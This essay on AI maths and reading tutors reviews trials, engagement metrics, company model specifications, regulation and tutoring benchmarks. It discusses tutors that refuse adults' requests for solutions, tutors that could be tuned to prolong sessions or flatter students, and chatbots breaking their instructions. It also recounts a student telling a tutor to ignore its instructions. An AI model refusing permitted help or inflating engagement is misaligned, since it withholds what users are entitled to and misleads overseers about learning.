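The two-year Khanmigo trial shows how little students may use a tutor even when it is free and on their screen. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed pupils who were behind in maths at 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In randomly chosen grades, pupils spent their remedial lessons on the practice website Khan Academy. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, gave hints and asked questions in a chat window but withheld answers. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the schools included other practice software.

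Pupils in the Khan Academy grades gained about 0.06 SD more per school year than the others, and about 0.08 SD more in the second year, when they practised most. The exercises alone could explain this. Pupils averaged 10.8 hours on the website in the second year. An earlier study of Khan Academy without the AI tutor had linked each hour of practice to a gain of 0.0047 SD on average, and 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that used the time most efficiently. For 10.8 hours, those rates predict

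10.8 × 0.0047 ≈ 0.05 SD

10.8 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.09 SD

and the trial's result lies between the two. Khanmigo may still have helped a little, since pupils got the website and the tutor together and the trial can't separate them.

Khanmigo can't have helped much if pupils rarely used it. The researchers had message records for 563 pupils in the second year. Of these, 96% tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, has called the tutor a "non-event" for most students, according to Chalkbeat.

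In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo's chat window open by itself soon after a page loaded, but pupils were no more likely to send a message. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reports that Khanmigo has since been redesigned to step in automatically after a mistake, as the NUMI tutor did. Pupils who ask for help before trying a problem get little more than a hint and some encouragement.

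### The five-percent problem

A learning product can look effective if its maker reports results only for the students who used it most. Laurence Holt described this in *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024). A Khan Academy study of 99 school districts had found a gain of 0.26 SD among students who used the website for at least the recommended 30 minutes a week, but only 4.7% of students used it that much.

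Suppose Khan Academy caused the whole 0.26 SD and did nothing for anyone else. The average gain across all students would be

0.047 × 0.26 ≈ 0.012 SD

which is far too small for a district to notice. Even the 0.26 SD is doubtful, because students who practise every week may be more motivated or have more committed teachers, and might have done just as well with paper worksheets.

Low use can result from a program's design rather than from the student. Holt describes a program that offered videos to struggling students but counted watching one as a hint and deducted points. Few students watched them.

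How people describe the Khanmigo trial also depends on which students they count. Sal Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, prefers 0.14 SD, which he describes as the result for students who stayed in remedial lessons for the whole second year. The researchers didn't compare those students directly. They divided the effect on all students by the share of the year that students spent in the lessons (roughly 0.084 ÷ 0.6 = 0.14). This assumes that students who leave the lessons keep none of the benefit. If they keep some, 0.14 is too high.

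Adding human support can raise students' use of an AI tutor, but perhaps not by enough. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials of an AI reading platform with 355 children in grades 1 to 5. Some children used it alone, while others had a human tutor who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but didn't teach reading. In one district the tutors were after-school staff, and in the other they were middle school students.

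Children working alone averaged about two minutes a week on the platform in one district and five in the other, although the schools had set aside time for it. Over 40% never used it at all. Those with a human tutor read 71% more stories in one district and 80% more in the other, but from a low base. In the first district, they went from 0.28 stories a week to 0.48. Over the whole programme, the tutors added about 22 minutes of use per child there and 98 minutes in the other district, but reading scores didn't improve. The platform's provider recommends 30 minutes a week, so the trials can't show what would happen if children used it that much.

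The maths tutor Goblins seems to have done better at getting students to take part. Its study covered 6,000 middle school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, in 2025–26. Teachers chose the problems, and students could talk to a cartoon version of their teacher. According to Barshay, the half of students who did at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on an end-of-year test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. Students were not randomly assigned to do more problems, so the more motivated ones may have done more and scored higher anyway.

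Goblins says two problems take about five minutes, so students could reach this target far more easily than Khan Academy's. Only 6% used Goblins for half an hour a week, which is close to Khan Academy's 4.7%. Goblins looks better in *What Makes Goblins So Engaging?*, where its chief executive, Sawyer Altman, compares the 4.7% with the 55% of Goblins students who, he says, achieved growth of 0.26 SD. But the 4.7% is the share of students who practised enough, regardless of how much they improved. If five minutes a week raises scores, Goblins is the better product, but it would take a randomised trial to establish that it does. Accelerate, which commissioned the study, hopes to arrange one.

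### What minutes, messages and ratings leave out

Each common measure of engagement can rise for reasons that have nothing to do with learning.

| Measure | Why it might rise when students learn more | Why it might rise anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | They practise more problems | The tutor takes longer over each problem |
| Messages | They ask questions and explain their steps | The tutor keeps asking for confirmation |
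| Return visits | They want to learn the next topic | They can't do their homework without the tutor |
| Ratings | The explanations were clear | The problems were easy, or the tutor flattered them |
| Mental effort | They are working on the idea being taught | The question is badly worded |

A count of pupils' messages to Khanmigo can mean little, because "say a joke" counts as much as "what is perpendicular?" In the Khanmigo records, about 39% of pupils' messages were short answers to the tutor's questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and 9% had nothing to do with the maths. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

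Oreopoulos and Low also checked which measures went with higher test scores among pupils who had Khan Academy. For each extra skill a pupil mastered per week, scores at the end of the term were 0.015 SD higher. Once the researchers accounted for mastered skills, neither minutes nor chats helped predict scores. The chats may still have helped pupils master skills, since any such benefit would already be counted in the skills measure. But the result suggests that a school that already knows which skills its pupils have mastered gains little from a report of their minutes and messages.

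Khan told Barshay that he plans to give students "credit" for using Khanmigo after a mistake, so that a second attempt with its help could count as one of five correct answers. More students would probably use the tutor, but some would get to five partly with its help, so the count of mastered skills would be a weaker sign of what they can do alone.

Counting the questions pupils attempt can also make a useful tutor look bad. Oreopoulos and colleagues found that NUMI's tutor made pupils slower but more accurate, so a company that judged it by that count would have dropped it.

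Students' opinions can't replace a test either. Students in the Turkish trial overestimated the hint tutor, and most people in the Bjorks' experiment underestimated interleaving. But opinions are sometimes right. Participants in the fencing experiment enjoyed the Socratic tutor more than written explanations, and it was also more effective.

Mental effort is more closely tied to learning than time spent with the tutor is, but it is hard to interpret. Altman writes that a few students complain about Goblins on the first day and ask for their old tool back. He thinks they complain because explaining their thinking takes effort, and he calls this "our proof that Goblins is working". Students would also complain about a tutor that misread their handwriting or asked confusing questions, so a company that treats complaints as evidence of success will have trouble discovering that its tutor is bad.

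### How chasing use can distort difficulty

The most direct evidence that students can use a product more without learning more comes from an online maths game. *Optimizing Challenge in an Educational Game Using Large-Scale Design Experiments*, by Lomas, Patel and colleagues, studied Battleship Numberline, in which players hit ships and submarines by estimating positions on a number line. Many game designers believe that people play longest when a game is moderately difficult. To test this, the researchers randomly varied target size in 10,478 sessions.

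Players hit the smallest targets 29% of the time and the largest 63% of the time. Those with the largest targets made 34% more attempts and played for 18% longer. In a second experiment, with almost 70,000 sessions, the researchers made some targets four times as wide as the game's original ones. They still found no point at which making the game easier drove players away.

The researchers then looked at 1,392 players who had made more than 30 attempts with decimals. Those with large targets improved more slowly. So players seem to have learned least per attempt from the designs that kept them playing longest.

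This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how much harm a tutor might do. An average session lasted only about a minute, and the extra time was about 11 seconds. Players who stay for more than 30 attempts are unusual, and nobody tested them outside the game. A large target also gives players less reason to aim precisely.

Even two measures of use can give opposite results. Players who clicked to find a hidden submarine made more attempts than those who typed a ship's position (17 versus 12) but played for less time (60 seconds versus 73). Typing is slower than clicking. A designer would choose submarines to increase attempts or ships to increase playing time, but neither measure shows which version taught more.

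Students may accept more difficulty if they choose it themselves. *Is difficulty overrated?* reports experiments in which the easiest levels of an online educational game motivated players most when researchers assigned levels at random, but moderately difficult levels motivated players most when they chose their own. People who pick a harder level may be more confident to begin with, but a tutor could still offer a choice between two useful problems and say which is harder.

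A tutor could also prolong a session by asking more questions. Suppose a student has written x + 2y = 200 for the farmer's field and explained that the river replaces one side. The tutor could set the next problem, or it could ask how confident she feels, whether she can explain it another way, and where else she might need a fence. Each question adds a message and perhaps a minute, but she may learn nothing from answering it.

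A tutor that asks questions naturally raises these figures. In the study by Hou and colleagues, the question-only tutor drew nearly three times as many messages as the one that answered. A team that wanted more messages would choose the question-only tutor without knowing whether students learned more from it. None of the LLM tutor trials described so far tested a tutor tuned to prolong conversations, so this risk is an inference from how the measures work.

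Longer practice can be worthwhile, as it seems to have been for the Python students who had the adaptive sequence. Engagement and learning can also both decline, as they did at the University of Maryland.

### Comparing two versions of a tutor

In this invented example, a company randomly gives students one of two versions of a fractions tutor for six sessions. Version A sets easy problems and asks several more questions after each correct answer. Version B sets harder problems and moves on as soon as the student has explained the answer. All the students take one test before the first session and another a week after the last, both without the tutor.

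| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each session | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Total practice | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| Average score before | 40% | 40% |
| Average score a week after | 52% | 50% |
| Gain | 12 points | 10 points |
| Gain per hour | 3 points | 5 points |

The last row comes from

gain per hour = (score after − score before) ÷ hours of practice.

Version A looks twice as good if we compare session lengths, but version B's students learned nearly as much in half the time. Version B is therefore clearly better in gain per hour, and its students have two hours left for something else. A school might still prefer version A for its extra two points if students would spend those two hours waiting for the lesson to end.

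Gain per hour can also be misleading. If a tutor taught one small trick in six minutes and then stopped, students might gain 1 point. That is a rate of 10 points per hour, but they would still know almost nothing about fractions. The company needs to look at the total gain too.

It also has to test the students who gave up. Suppose half of version B's students left early and learned nothing, and the 10-point gain was the average for those who stayed. The average gain for all of version B's students would then be only 5 points, and version A would be the better choice for most schools.

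### What companies say they want

Companies often choose between designs with A/B tests, which show different versions to randomly chosen users and compare the results. Some use algorithms that automatically send more users to whichever version is ahead. An algorithm set to maximise minutes will pick version A. *Interface design optimization as a multi-armed bandit problem* (Lomas, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2016) tried such algorithms on an educational game and found them efficient, but concluded that people must stay involved to make sure the software optimises the right measure.

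Duolingo, the language-learning app, told shareholders in a letter that it would prioritise "teaching better and user growth" in 2026, even though this would reduce its short-term financial results. In its *DUOL Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, the company said it planned thousands of A/B tests that year, along with larger projects to teach languages better, improve the free version and develop its maths, music and chess courses. It added, "All of this is in service of growing DAUs faster." DAUs (daily active users) are the people who use the app on a given day, and Duolingo wants 100 million of them in 2028.

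Daily practice can be good for learners, since spacing helps memory, and people may return because they are making progress. But Duolingo loses a daily user when someone learns enough Spanish for a holiday and then stops, even though that person got what they wanted. The app's streak, which counts consecutive days of practice, is also an imperfect measure of learning, because a learner can keep it going with one short lesson a day, even if the lesson is too easy to teach them anything.

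Making more money and getting more use can also require different designs. According to CX Dive, only about 10% of Duolingo's monthly users pay. Adding friction to the free version had been the fastest way to earn more, but it slowed the growth in daily users. This kind of friction makes the app harder to use without making learners think harder about the language. The Next Web reports that Duolingo's shares fell 14% after its chief executive explained the decision to put use ahead of revenue.

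These statements show what Duolingo wants to increase, but not that it makes lessons too easy or that its users learn less as a result. Executives talking to investors naturally emphasise growth, and the company may use other measures when it designs lessons.

Other companies have different incentives. Khan Academy with Khanmigo costs schools about $15 per student per year, however many messages students send. Each LLM reply costs money to produce, so a company paid this way saves money when conversations are short. It may still want high usage figures to show a school district that is deciding whether to renew. Altman says Goblins wants to maximise students' growth per minute of use, which is a better aim than maximising the minutes, provided someone measures the growth independently.

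Schools can influence these incentives through the way they pay. Education Next discusses paying vendors only for the time students use a program, or only for growth in achievement. Paying for time would keep schools from paying for software that nobody opens, but it would reward version A for being slow. Paying for growth is closer to what schools want, but without a fair comparison group, they would also pay for progress students would have made anyway, and vendors would have a reason to seek out students already likely to improve.

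## What should a tutor be instructed to do?

Even a company that judges its tutor by how much students learn has to turn that aim into instructions. Many developers begin with "never give the answer". A tutor can follow this rule and still leave a student stuck, because the rule doesn't specify what to do next.

### What a ban on answers leaves out

Ahtisham and colleagues replayed 150 impasses to three versions of their chemistry tutor. In one of them, a student was working on a cobalt sample with an average atomic mass of 58.9901, made up of two forms with masses of 58.9332 and 59.9338. The tutor asked how the two masses related to the average, and the student suggested that the average was greater than both. The student was missing the idea that an average must lie between the values it combines, which the whole problem depends on.

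The baseline version, which was instructed only to respond as a tutor, told the student the step was wrong and gave the full method, including the equation. The second version was instructed to guide the student instead of giving the answer. It told the student to test the idea, then asked two questions about the fractions of each form of cobalt, without saying what was wrong. The third version, which had the five-part prompt described in the first section, explained only that the average falls between the two masses, then asked how the student could use this to find the percentages, leaving the student to work out the rest.

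The table shows how often each version used some of its main moves. A reply could contain several.

| What the reply did | Baseline | No direct answers | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 50.7% | 0% | 19.3% |
| Gave a hint or part of the answer | 43.3% | 0% | 39.3% |
| Asked a follow-up question | 62.7% | 100% | 35.3% |
| Addressed a wrong answer | 37.3% | 33.3% | 16.0% |
| Number of different combinations of moves | 14 | 3 | 51 |

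The second version's instructions banned answers but allowed hints, yet it never gave a hint. With the full prompt, the tutor's replies were more varied and depended on the kind of trouble a student was having. When students asked for help, the tutor usually asked one of its scripted questions (56%), and when they gave an unsure answer, it usually confirmed or expanded on it (74%).

More varied replies aren't necessarily better. After a conceptual error, the baseline version addressed the error every time, while the version with the full prompt did so only 38% of the time. Addressing the error was the move that seemed to help more the longer students stayed stuck, so the full prompt may have been worse in this respect than the baseline's minimal one.

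The third column also isn't a fair test of the prompt alone, because it contains the replies students actually received from GPT-4o, while a newer model, GPT-5.6, wrote the other two columns. The first two columns can be compared more fairly because they came from the same model. No student saw the replies in those columns, so comparing them shows how instructions change a tutor's behaviour, but not which version teaches more.

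A single rule about when to give answers can't work for every tutor. Liu and colleagues found that college teachers' own chatbots gave answers too early in 8.6% of conversations and guided students more than necessary in 5.7%, for example by asking Socratic questions about a definition the student could look up. One chatbot gave answers too early in about 54% of its conversations, while another guided students too much in 43%. A stricter ban on answers would improve the first chatbot but make the second worse.

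The extra instructions that reduced these chatbots' factual errors also cut excessive guidance from 17.5% of conversations to 0.8%, but early answers rose from 6.0% to 9.8%. With only 100 people in each group, that rise could be due to chance. It would also be expected if telling a model to ask fewer questions makes it more likely to give answers.

### What AI companies tell their models

A tutor's developer usually starts with a general-purpose model that its maker has already trained to behave in certain ways. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. Tutors constantly meet situations their instructions don't address, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in such situations.

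Human agency is one of the five core values in OpenAI's revised Model Spec. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". That fairly describes a tutor's purpose, but it doesn't settle what to do with a stuck student. Giving the answer respects the student's choice, while asking a question may do more for their understanding.

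According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), people may decide on reflection that the harder choice serves them better, and the model can help them think about that. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have already made. So a tutor built on these principles could remind an adult that she has an exam on Friday and suggest one more attempt. If she still wants the solution, the tutor shouldn't refuse on the assumption that she really wants to struggle.

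Mowshowitz criticises the revision because many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. Instructions for a tutor could have the same flaw. An example in which a child asks for a whole essay teaches the model little. It would be more useful to show what the tutor should do for a pupil who has tried twice and wants only the next line.

The Spec also ranks OpenAI's own rules above the developer's instructions, and the developer's above the user's. In an example from the first version, published in May 2024, a developer has told the model to offer hints instead of complete answers, and a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints. Mowshowitz reports that the ranking is essentially unchanged in the new version, so a school's tutor can still refuse a student who demands the answer.

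The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* justifies giving developers so much freedom by arguing that those who restrict users too much will be less competitive. This argument is weak for tutors because pupils generally have to use whatever tutor their school has bought, even if it's bad. Students who can choose may pick the tutor that gives answers fastest.

Another rule in the revised Spec is that the model shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). A tutor that followed this rule wouldn't praise a wrong answer such as 2x + 2y = 200. But OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

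Anthropic's constitution for Claude says Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities. The constitution also says Claude shouldn't flatter people or encourage them to use it more than is good for them.

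Homework falls between these cases. A student who types "solve this" wants the problem finished, but the course is meant to help them learn. The constitution lets Claude infer from context that someone's dependence on it isn't in their interest, but a pasted equation gives little evidence of who sent it or why.

Under the constitution, a developer can narrow what Claude does, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. A tutor may therefore hold back the solution but shouldn't pretend that it has none.

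### Modes for learning

The three companies also offer learning modes, which lead students through a problem with questions and smaller steps. OpenAI launched study mode in ChatGPT in July 2025, and Google launched Guided Learning in Gemini the following month. Anthropic introduced a learning mode for universities in April 2025 and opened it to all Claude users that August.

All three started as options that students could turn off at any time. This suits people who want to learn and recognise when they need to work something out themselves. It helps much less with students who only want to finish, because they can switch to an ordinary chat with the same model in one click. Half of the programming students given a similar switch used it.

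Since then, companies have started making some of these decisions for younger users. TechRadar's *ChatGPT refusing to do teenagers' homework is exactly how AI should behave* praises a ChatGPT feature for teenagers that declines to do their homework. *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026) announced in November that Google has brought Guided Learning to Search and to Google Classroom, its software for running classes, and is changing the controls it gives schools.

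Google built Guided Learning on LearnLM, a model it trained around five teaching principles: encourage active learning, manage cognitive load, adapt to the learner, stimulate curiosity, and deepen metacognition (students' awareness of their own thinking). These principles can conflict. When a student has been stuck for three turns, asking another question would encourage active learning, but showing a worked step would better manage cognitive load.

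In the British trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, human tutors resolved this conflict by cutting LearnLM's questions short. A developer who wants an AI tutor to work without human tutors has to write down when they would have stepped in.

### What governments ask for

The most detailed official guidance on tutoring behaviour is the UK Department for Education's product safety standards for generative AI. The standards are written for developers and suppliers, and describe what AI products for schools and colleges in England should do. In January 2026 the department added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation.

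Under these standards, a product for pupils shouldn't give full answers by default. It should ask for the pupil's input and then give help in stages. Developers should also avoid flattery and other manipulative tactics, including ones that keep pupils using the product longer. The product should look for signs of distress and direct pupils to human support.

Staged help is a better rule than a ban on answers, because it covers what the tutor should do after a hint fails. Under the standards, developers still decide how quickly to move from one stage to the next, which is the harder part of the assistance dilemma. The standards aren't law, although a school can require the products it buys to meet them. They also do little for a pupil who uses a general-purpose chatbot at home.

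Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems in schools and universities that infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A tutor that detects confusion from a student's lowered brow would therefore generally be illegal there. The ban doesn't cover emotions inferred from text alone, so the tutor could still respond to a student who writes "i dont get it".

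The Act also bans manipulative techniques, but only if they seriously distort people's behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A tutor that adds a few pointless questions to lengthen a session is very unlikely to be covered by the ban. Schools that want to prevent this will have to prohibit it in their contracts.

### Who should set the level of challenge?

If a student asks for the answer when the tutor's instructions call for another attempt, the student, teachers, parents and developers could all claim the right to decide what the tutor does.

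The case for overriding the student is that people are poor judges of how much they are learning, as the Turkish trial showed. Homework also matters to the teacher, who can't tell what the class can do if students copy the answers.

But students know things about their situation that a tutor doesn't. They may want the answer only to check their own work, as some of the Zhongkao pupils did, or they may be ill, short of time, or already sure of the method. There is also little evidence for withholding answers, since no trial has isolated its effect. An uncertain gain in learning is not a strong enough reason to refuse an adult's clear request.

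When a student asks for the solution, a tutor can delay it until the student has made an attempt, or show it and then set a similar problem. Either keeps some of the practice. Refusing outright is probably the worst way to override the request, because it leaves the student with nothing.

Young children in class have the weakest claim to choose the difficulty themselves, because they can't easily weigh ten minutes of frustration against doing better on next month's test, so their teacher should choose it. This isn't a reason to give them less help. Young children often do better when they see a worked example first, and a child who asks for help may well need it.

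For teenagers, the teacher could set a rule for each assignment and let the student make choices within it. On a worksheet about perimeters, the rule might be one attempt before any hint and a full solution after three. The student could decide whether to ask for a hint, skip to another problem or come back tomorrow. Teenagers should have more say over revision that nobody will mark, partly because they will soon have to manage their own studying.

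Parents matter most when there is no teacher, such as when a family pays for a tutoring app. They may know that a child is exhausted or gives up too easily, but they often don't know what the class has covered. It seems reasonable to let parents require the child to attempt a problem before seeing the solution, but not to let them switch off help for a distressed child.

These claims can conflict. For example, a pupil might still be stuck on the farmer's field problem after three turns at ten at night, when the teacher's rule allows only hints but a parent types "just tell her". The tutor could explain the step, tell the pupil and parent that it will mark the problem as solved with help, and give only hints on the other problems. This would let the pupil get to bed without misleading the teacher.

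At university, instructors can reasonably restrict help on graded work. On other work, students should decide how much help to get, since the German economics experiment suggests that a compulsory delay can do harm. Adults learning on their own should always make that decision themselves. The tutor can recommend another attempt once, and should then do what they ask.

Developers have to set a default difficulty for when nobody else has chosen one. But they know least about the individual student, and some earn more when people use the product for longer. So their fixed rules should cover honesty and safety, and leave the difficulty to people closer to the student. OpenAI's 2025 Spec allowed for rules that differ by a user's age, which OpenAI could give priority over the developer's instructions. But age is a crude guide to what a student knows, since a 15-year-old may know more algebra than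 a parent returning to college.

### A short specification for a tutor

The specification below is the author's synthesis. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the reasons given for each line vary in strength.

| Part | Instruction (author's synthesis) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Help the student solve the next problem of this kind without you. | The Turkish hint tutor more than doubled practice marks but didn't raise exam marks. |
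| When to ask | Ask for an attempt if the student has learned what it requires. Ask one question at a time. If they lack a fact or a convention, tell them. | Trying first often helps students who have relevant knowledge. A student can't work out a convention by reasoning. |
| Escalation limit | If a question fails, say what is wrong with the answer. After three stuck replies in a row, show the step and explain it, then set a similar problem. | In the logs studied by Ahtisham and colleagues, the advantage of scripted questions had almost gone by the fourth stuck turn. |
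| Truthfulness | Never call a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. Accept other valid methods. Say when you aren't sure. | Learners reported only about 15% of a chatbot's errors, and beginners are the least able to spot them. |
| Disclosure | Say at the start that you will hold back full solutions, and when you will show them. Never pretend not to know. | Chatbots in the study by Liu and colleagues failed to explain their role in 33.4% of conversations. |
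| Exits | Let anyone stop or skip a problem. Give adults the solution if they still want it after one suggestion to try again. For pupils, follow the teacher's rule, but stop questioning if they are distressed, need access support or face a technical fault. | Human tutors often had to cut LearnLM's questions short to avoid exasperating pupils. |
| Forbidden objectives | Don't try to increase minutes, messages, return visits or ratings. Once the student has shown they understand, move on. | In Battleship Numberline, easier targets kept people playing longer, but those players improved more slowly. |

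In the farmer's field problem, a tutor following these instructions would first ask which sides need a fence. If the student says all four, it would say that the river closes off one side and ask what that changes. If two more replies show that she is still stuck, it would explain why x + 2y = 200 is correct. It would then move the river to one of the shorter sides and ask for the new equation. The answer is 2x + y = 200, so she can't get it by copying the first equation.

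The limit of three stuck replies is a judgement call, because recovery in the chemistry course declined gradually. CoMeT also gives the answer after about three rounds of help, while the Socratic tutor in the fencing experiment withheld it for up to six replies and still did well. A teacher could reasonably choose a limit of two for a tired class of ten-year-olds or five for physics undergraduates.

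The tutor may not have the information it needs to follow the instruction on when to ask. LearnLM's prompt in the British trial included the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception, but nothing about earlier sessions. With only that information, a tutor can't tell whether a pupil has forgotten last week's lesson or missed it. The school or developer should supply a record of what the class has covered, or the tutor should ask the pupil.

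Telling students that the tutor requires an attempt before it gives a solution has a drawback, because they can type nonsense until the solution appears. But hiding the rule would leave them guessing whether the tutor can't help or is withholding help. Students also have to know about a limit to question it, and *Building AI Companions that Prioritise Learning over Performance* (2026) lists transparency and the right to question AI-supported decisions among its principles of responsible design.

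Writing an instruction also doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. The teachers' chatbots skipped a required step in 53.8% of conversations and broke an explicit restriction in 16.6%, according to Liu and colleagues. Their extra instructions reduced skipped steps only from 43.9% to 32.2%. If a model followed each of the seven lines in 95% of conversations, and its lapses were independent, it would follow all seven in only

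0.95⁷ ≈ 70%

of them. Developers should therefore move what they can out of the prompt. Ordinary software can keep count of stuck replies and release the worked step at the limit, as the old rule-based tutors did with their last hint. It can also show the opening message and a "stop" button every time. The model still has to judge whether a reply shows that the student is stuck, which is difficult enough.

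The rule in the last line of the table can't work as a prompt alone. A model doesn't usually have figures for return visits, and telling it to ignore them won't stop a company from testing two prompts and keeping the one that produces longer sessions. The rule has to bind the people who choose between versions, so it belongs in the company's policy and its contracts with schools as well as in the tutor's instructions.

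## How can anyone check that a tutor's challenge helps?

Instructions only describe how a tutor should behave, so someone still has to check what it does with students and whether they learn more as a result. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* examined 88 studies of LLM tutors, and 77 of them assessed the quality of the teaching. Only ten measured how much people learned, and only one of those met the review's strict standard for testing whether learning lasted or carried over to new material. Many of the other studies weren't meant to measure learning, so the lack of evidence is a gap in the field more than a fault in each study.

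An auditor can test a tutor by examining single replies, whole conversations with simulated students, records of real use, or what students can later do on their own. Each of these tests is slower and more expensive than the one before, but comes closer to showing whether the difficulty was worth it.

### Scoring one reply at a time

The easiest check to run is a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases for comparing models. A model receives the start of a tutoring conversation, usually ending with a student's mistake or question, and writes the next reply. People or another model then score that reply.

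MRBench, released by Maurya and colleagues in December 2024, has 192 such conversations and eight criteria, including whether the reply identifies the mistake and whether it reveals the answer. *AITutor-EvalKit* (2025) describes a competition in which teams trained programs to score replies automatically on four of the criteria. However, Srinivasa, Che and colleagues point out in *TutorBench* (2025) that GPT-4 already gets nearly perfect marks on MRBench. Both tutors in the Turkish trial also used GPT-4, and neither raised exam scores.

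Srinivasa and colleagues, who work at the company Scale AI, built a harder benchmark with 1,490 cases from six science, maths and computing subjects. The model has to answer a follow-up question, assess a student's work or give a hint. Experts wrote between 3 and 39 pass-or-fail criteria for each case. Important criteria count for 5 points and minor ones for 1, and some serious faults, such as revealing the answer in a hint, cost 5 points:

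score = total points earned, minus penalties ÷ total points available

Suppose a model has to give a hint about the farmer's field. It can earn 5 points for drawing attention to the river, 1 for saying what the student got right and 1 for a friendly tone. A reply that does all three scores 100%, but if it also gives the equation, it loses 5 points and scores (5 + 1 + 1 − 5) ÷ 7 ≈ 29%.

In late November 2026, Muse Spark led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *TutorBench* page with 68.6%, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro with 56.6%. The leaderboard didn't include the newest models from the leading companies. The scores look low partly because Srinivasa and colleagues kept only cases on which at least three of five leading models had scored below 50%. A score of 57% therefore doesn't mean that a model fails at almost half of everyday tutoring.

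Other benchmarks score different skills. *From Solver to Tutor* introduces one for primary and middle school maths that includes "Challenge" among six principles of good teaching. *MathTutorBench* (2025) reports that models good at solving problems aren't necessarily good at teaching, and that results get worse in longer conversations. It recommends using the benchmark to choose between models, not to replace studies of learning.

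A single reply can't show whether a tutor adapts. "Which sides need a fence?" is a good response to a student's first mistake but a poor one to the third. If only the first reply is scored, a tutor that asks this every time gets the same score as one that would go on to explain. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) makes a similar criticism of existing benchmarks, which mostly score replies in isolation.

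An auditor can learn a little more by changing one detail of a case and comparing the replies. *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (Borchers and Shou, 2025) took 75 situations from a rule-based tutor, removed information such as the student's error from the prompt, and collected 1,350 replies from three older models. According to *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, the replies depended only weakly on the student's errors, even where the teaching should have changed.

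The same method would work for impasses. An auditor could show a tutor the same wrong equation after one failed hint and after four. If the tutor gives the same kind of help both times, it isn't responding to how long the student has been stuck. If the help changes, the auditor still wouldn't know whether the change is an improvement, because no student has tried to use it.

### Letting a model play the student

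Developers can test whole conversations by having a second LLM play the student. They can give two tutors simulated students who make the same mistake and repeat the conversations hundreds of times. The results are useful only if the simulated student reacts to help as a real one would.

In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this on almost 2,000 online chats between human maths tutors and middle school pupils. At each pupil turn, a model predicted the pupil's next message from the conversation so far. The researchers only prompted some models to act like a student, sometimes adding a personality profile or an example chat, and trained others on real pupils' messages.

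| Compared with the real pupil | Models with instructions only | Models trained on pupils' messages |
|---|---|---|
| Did the same kind of thing, such as answering or asking | 50–58% of turns | 66–68% of turns |
| Made the same error, when the pupil made one | 1–3% | 5–8% |
| Average message length, one model of each type (real pupils: 4.1 words) | 10.9 words | 2.3 words |

When a tutor asked one pupil whether they were happy to enter their answer, the pupil wrote "yes". A model given only instructions wrote, "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D."

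Predicting a pupil's exact mistake is a demanding test, and nobody knows how well a perfect simulator would do. A simulated class could still be useful if it made roughly the right mix of mistakes. But the models given only instructions also gave too many correct answers, much like the model that Worden and colleagues asked to predict pupils' results. If a simulated student recovers after almost any hint, a tutor that gives poor hints will look good.

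Giving a model more detail about the student improves its simulation only to a limited extent. *DeepTutor* (2026) gives each simulated learner a profile of the topics they know well, partly or not at all. (Its benchmark, TutorBench, is different from Scale AI's benchmark of the same name.) Scarlatos and colleagues went further and gave a model a summary of how the student behaved in the conversation it was simulating. The model still reproduced only 19% of the student's errors.

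Simulated students are also too patient. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) cites a study in which they rarely showed frustration and accepted feedback without resistance. Tests with them can't show when a tutor's questions would make a real student give up.

To provide more realistic difficulties, *TutorCaseBench* draws on 300 published case studies of students who struggled with learning or behaviour. LLMs turned these into 923 short dialogues, each ending with a problem such as the student refusing to work or withdrawing. The model being tested then writes either the next reply or a plan for the following weeks. It passes if it does at least one thing that worked in the original case.

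The best of 11 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 55.8% of the time, with 67.0% on next replies and 43.3% on long-term plans. Every model failed a case in which a quiet student got nervous while helping to teach a science lesson. The real teacher had sat down among the students and let him lead, but the models helped too much by continuing to coach and encourage him.

*TutorCaseBench* has limits too. The model writes only one reply in each six-turn dialogue, so the benchmark tests its judgement in a difficult moment, not over a whole conversation. A response that differs from the case study might also have worked.

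Most of these tests rely on an LLM to grade the tutor. On TutorBench, the grader agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other (0.78 compared with 0.75). *SIT-Eval* (2026), which scores every tutor reply in a generated conversation, reports that its grader is 84.4% accurate. That may be good enough for comparing averages over thousands of replies. It is too unreliable for judging one student's session. If a grader is right about 84.4% of replies and its errors are independent, the chance that it is right about all ten replies in a conversation is

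0.844¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

### Reading what happened with real students

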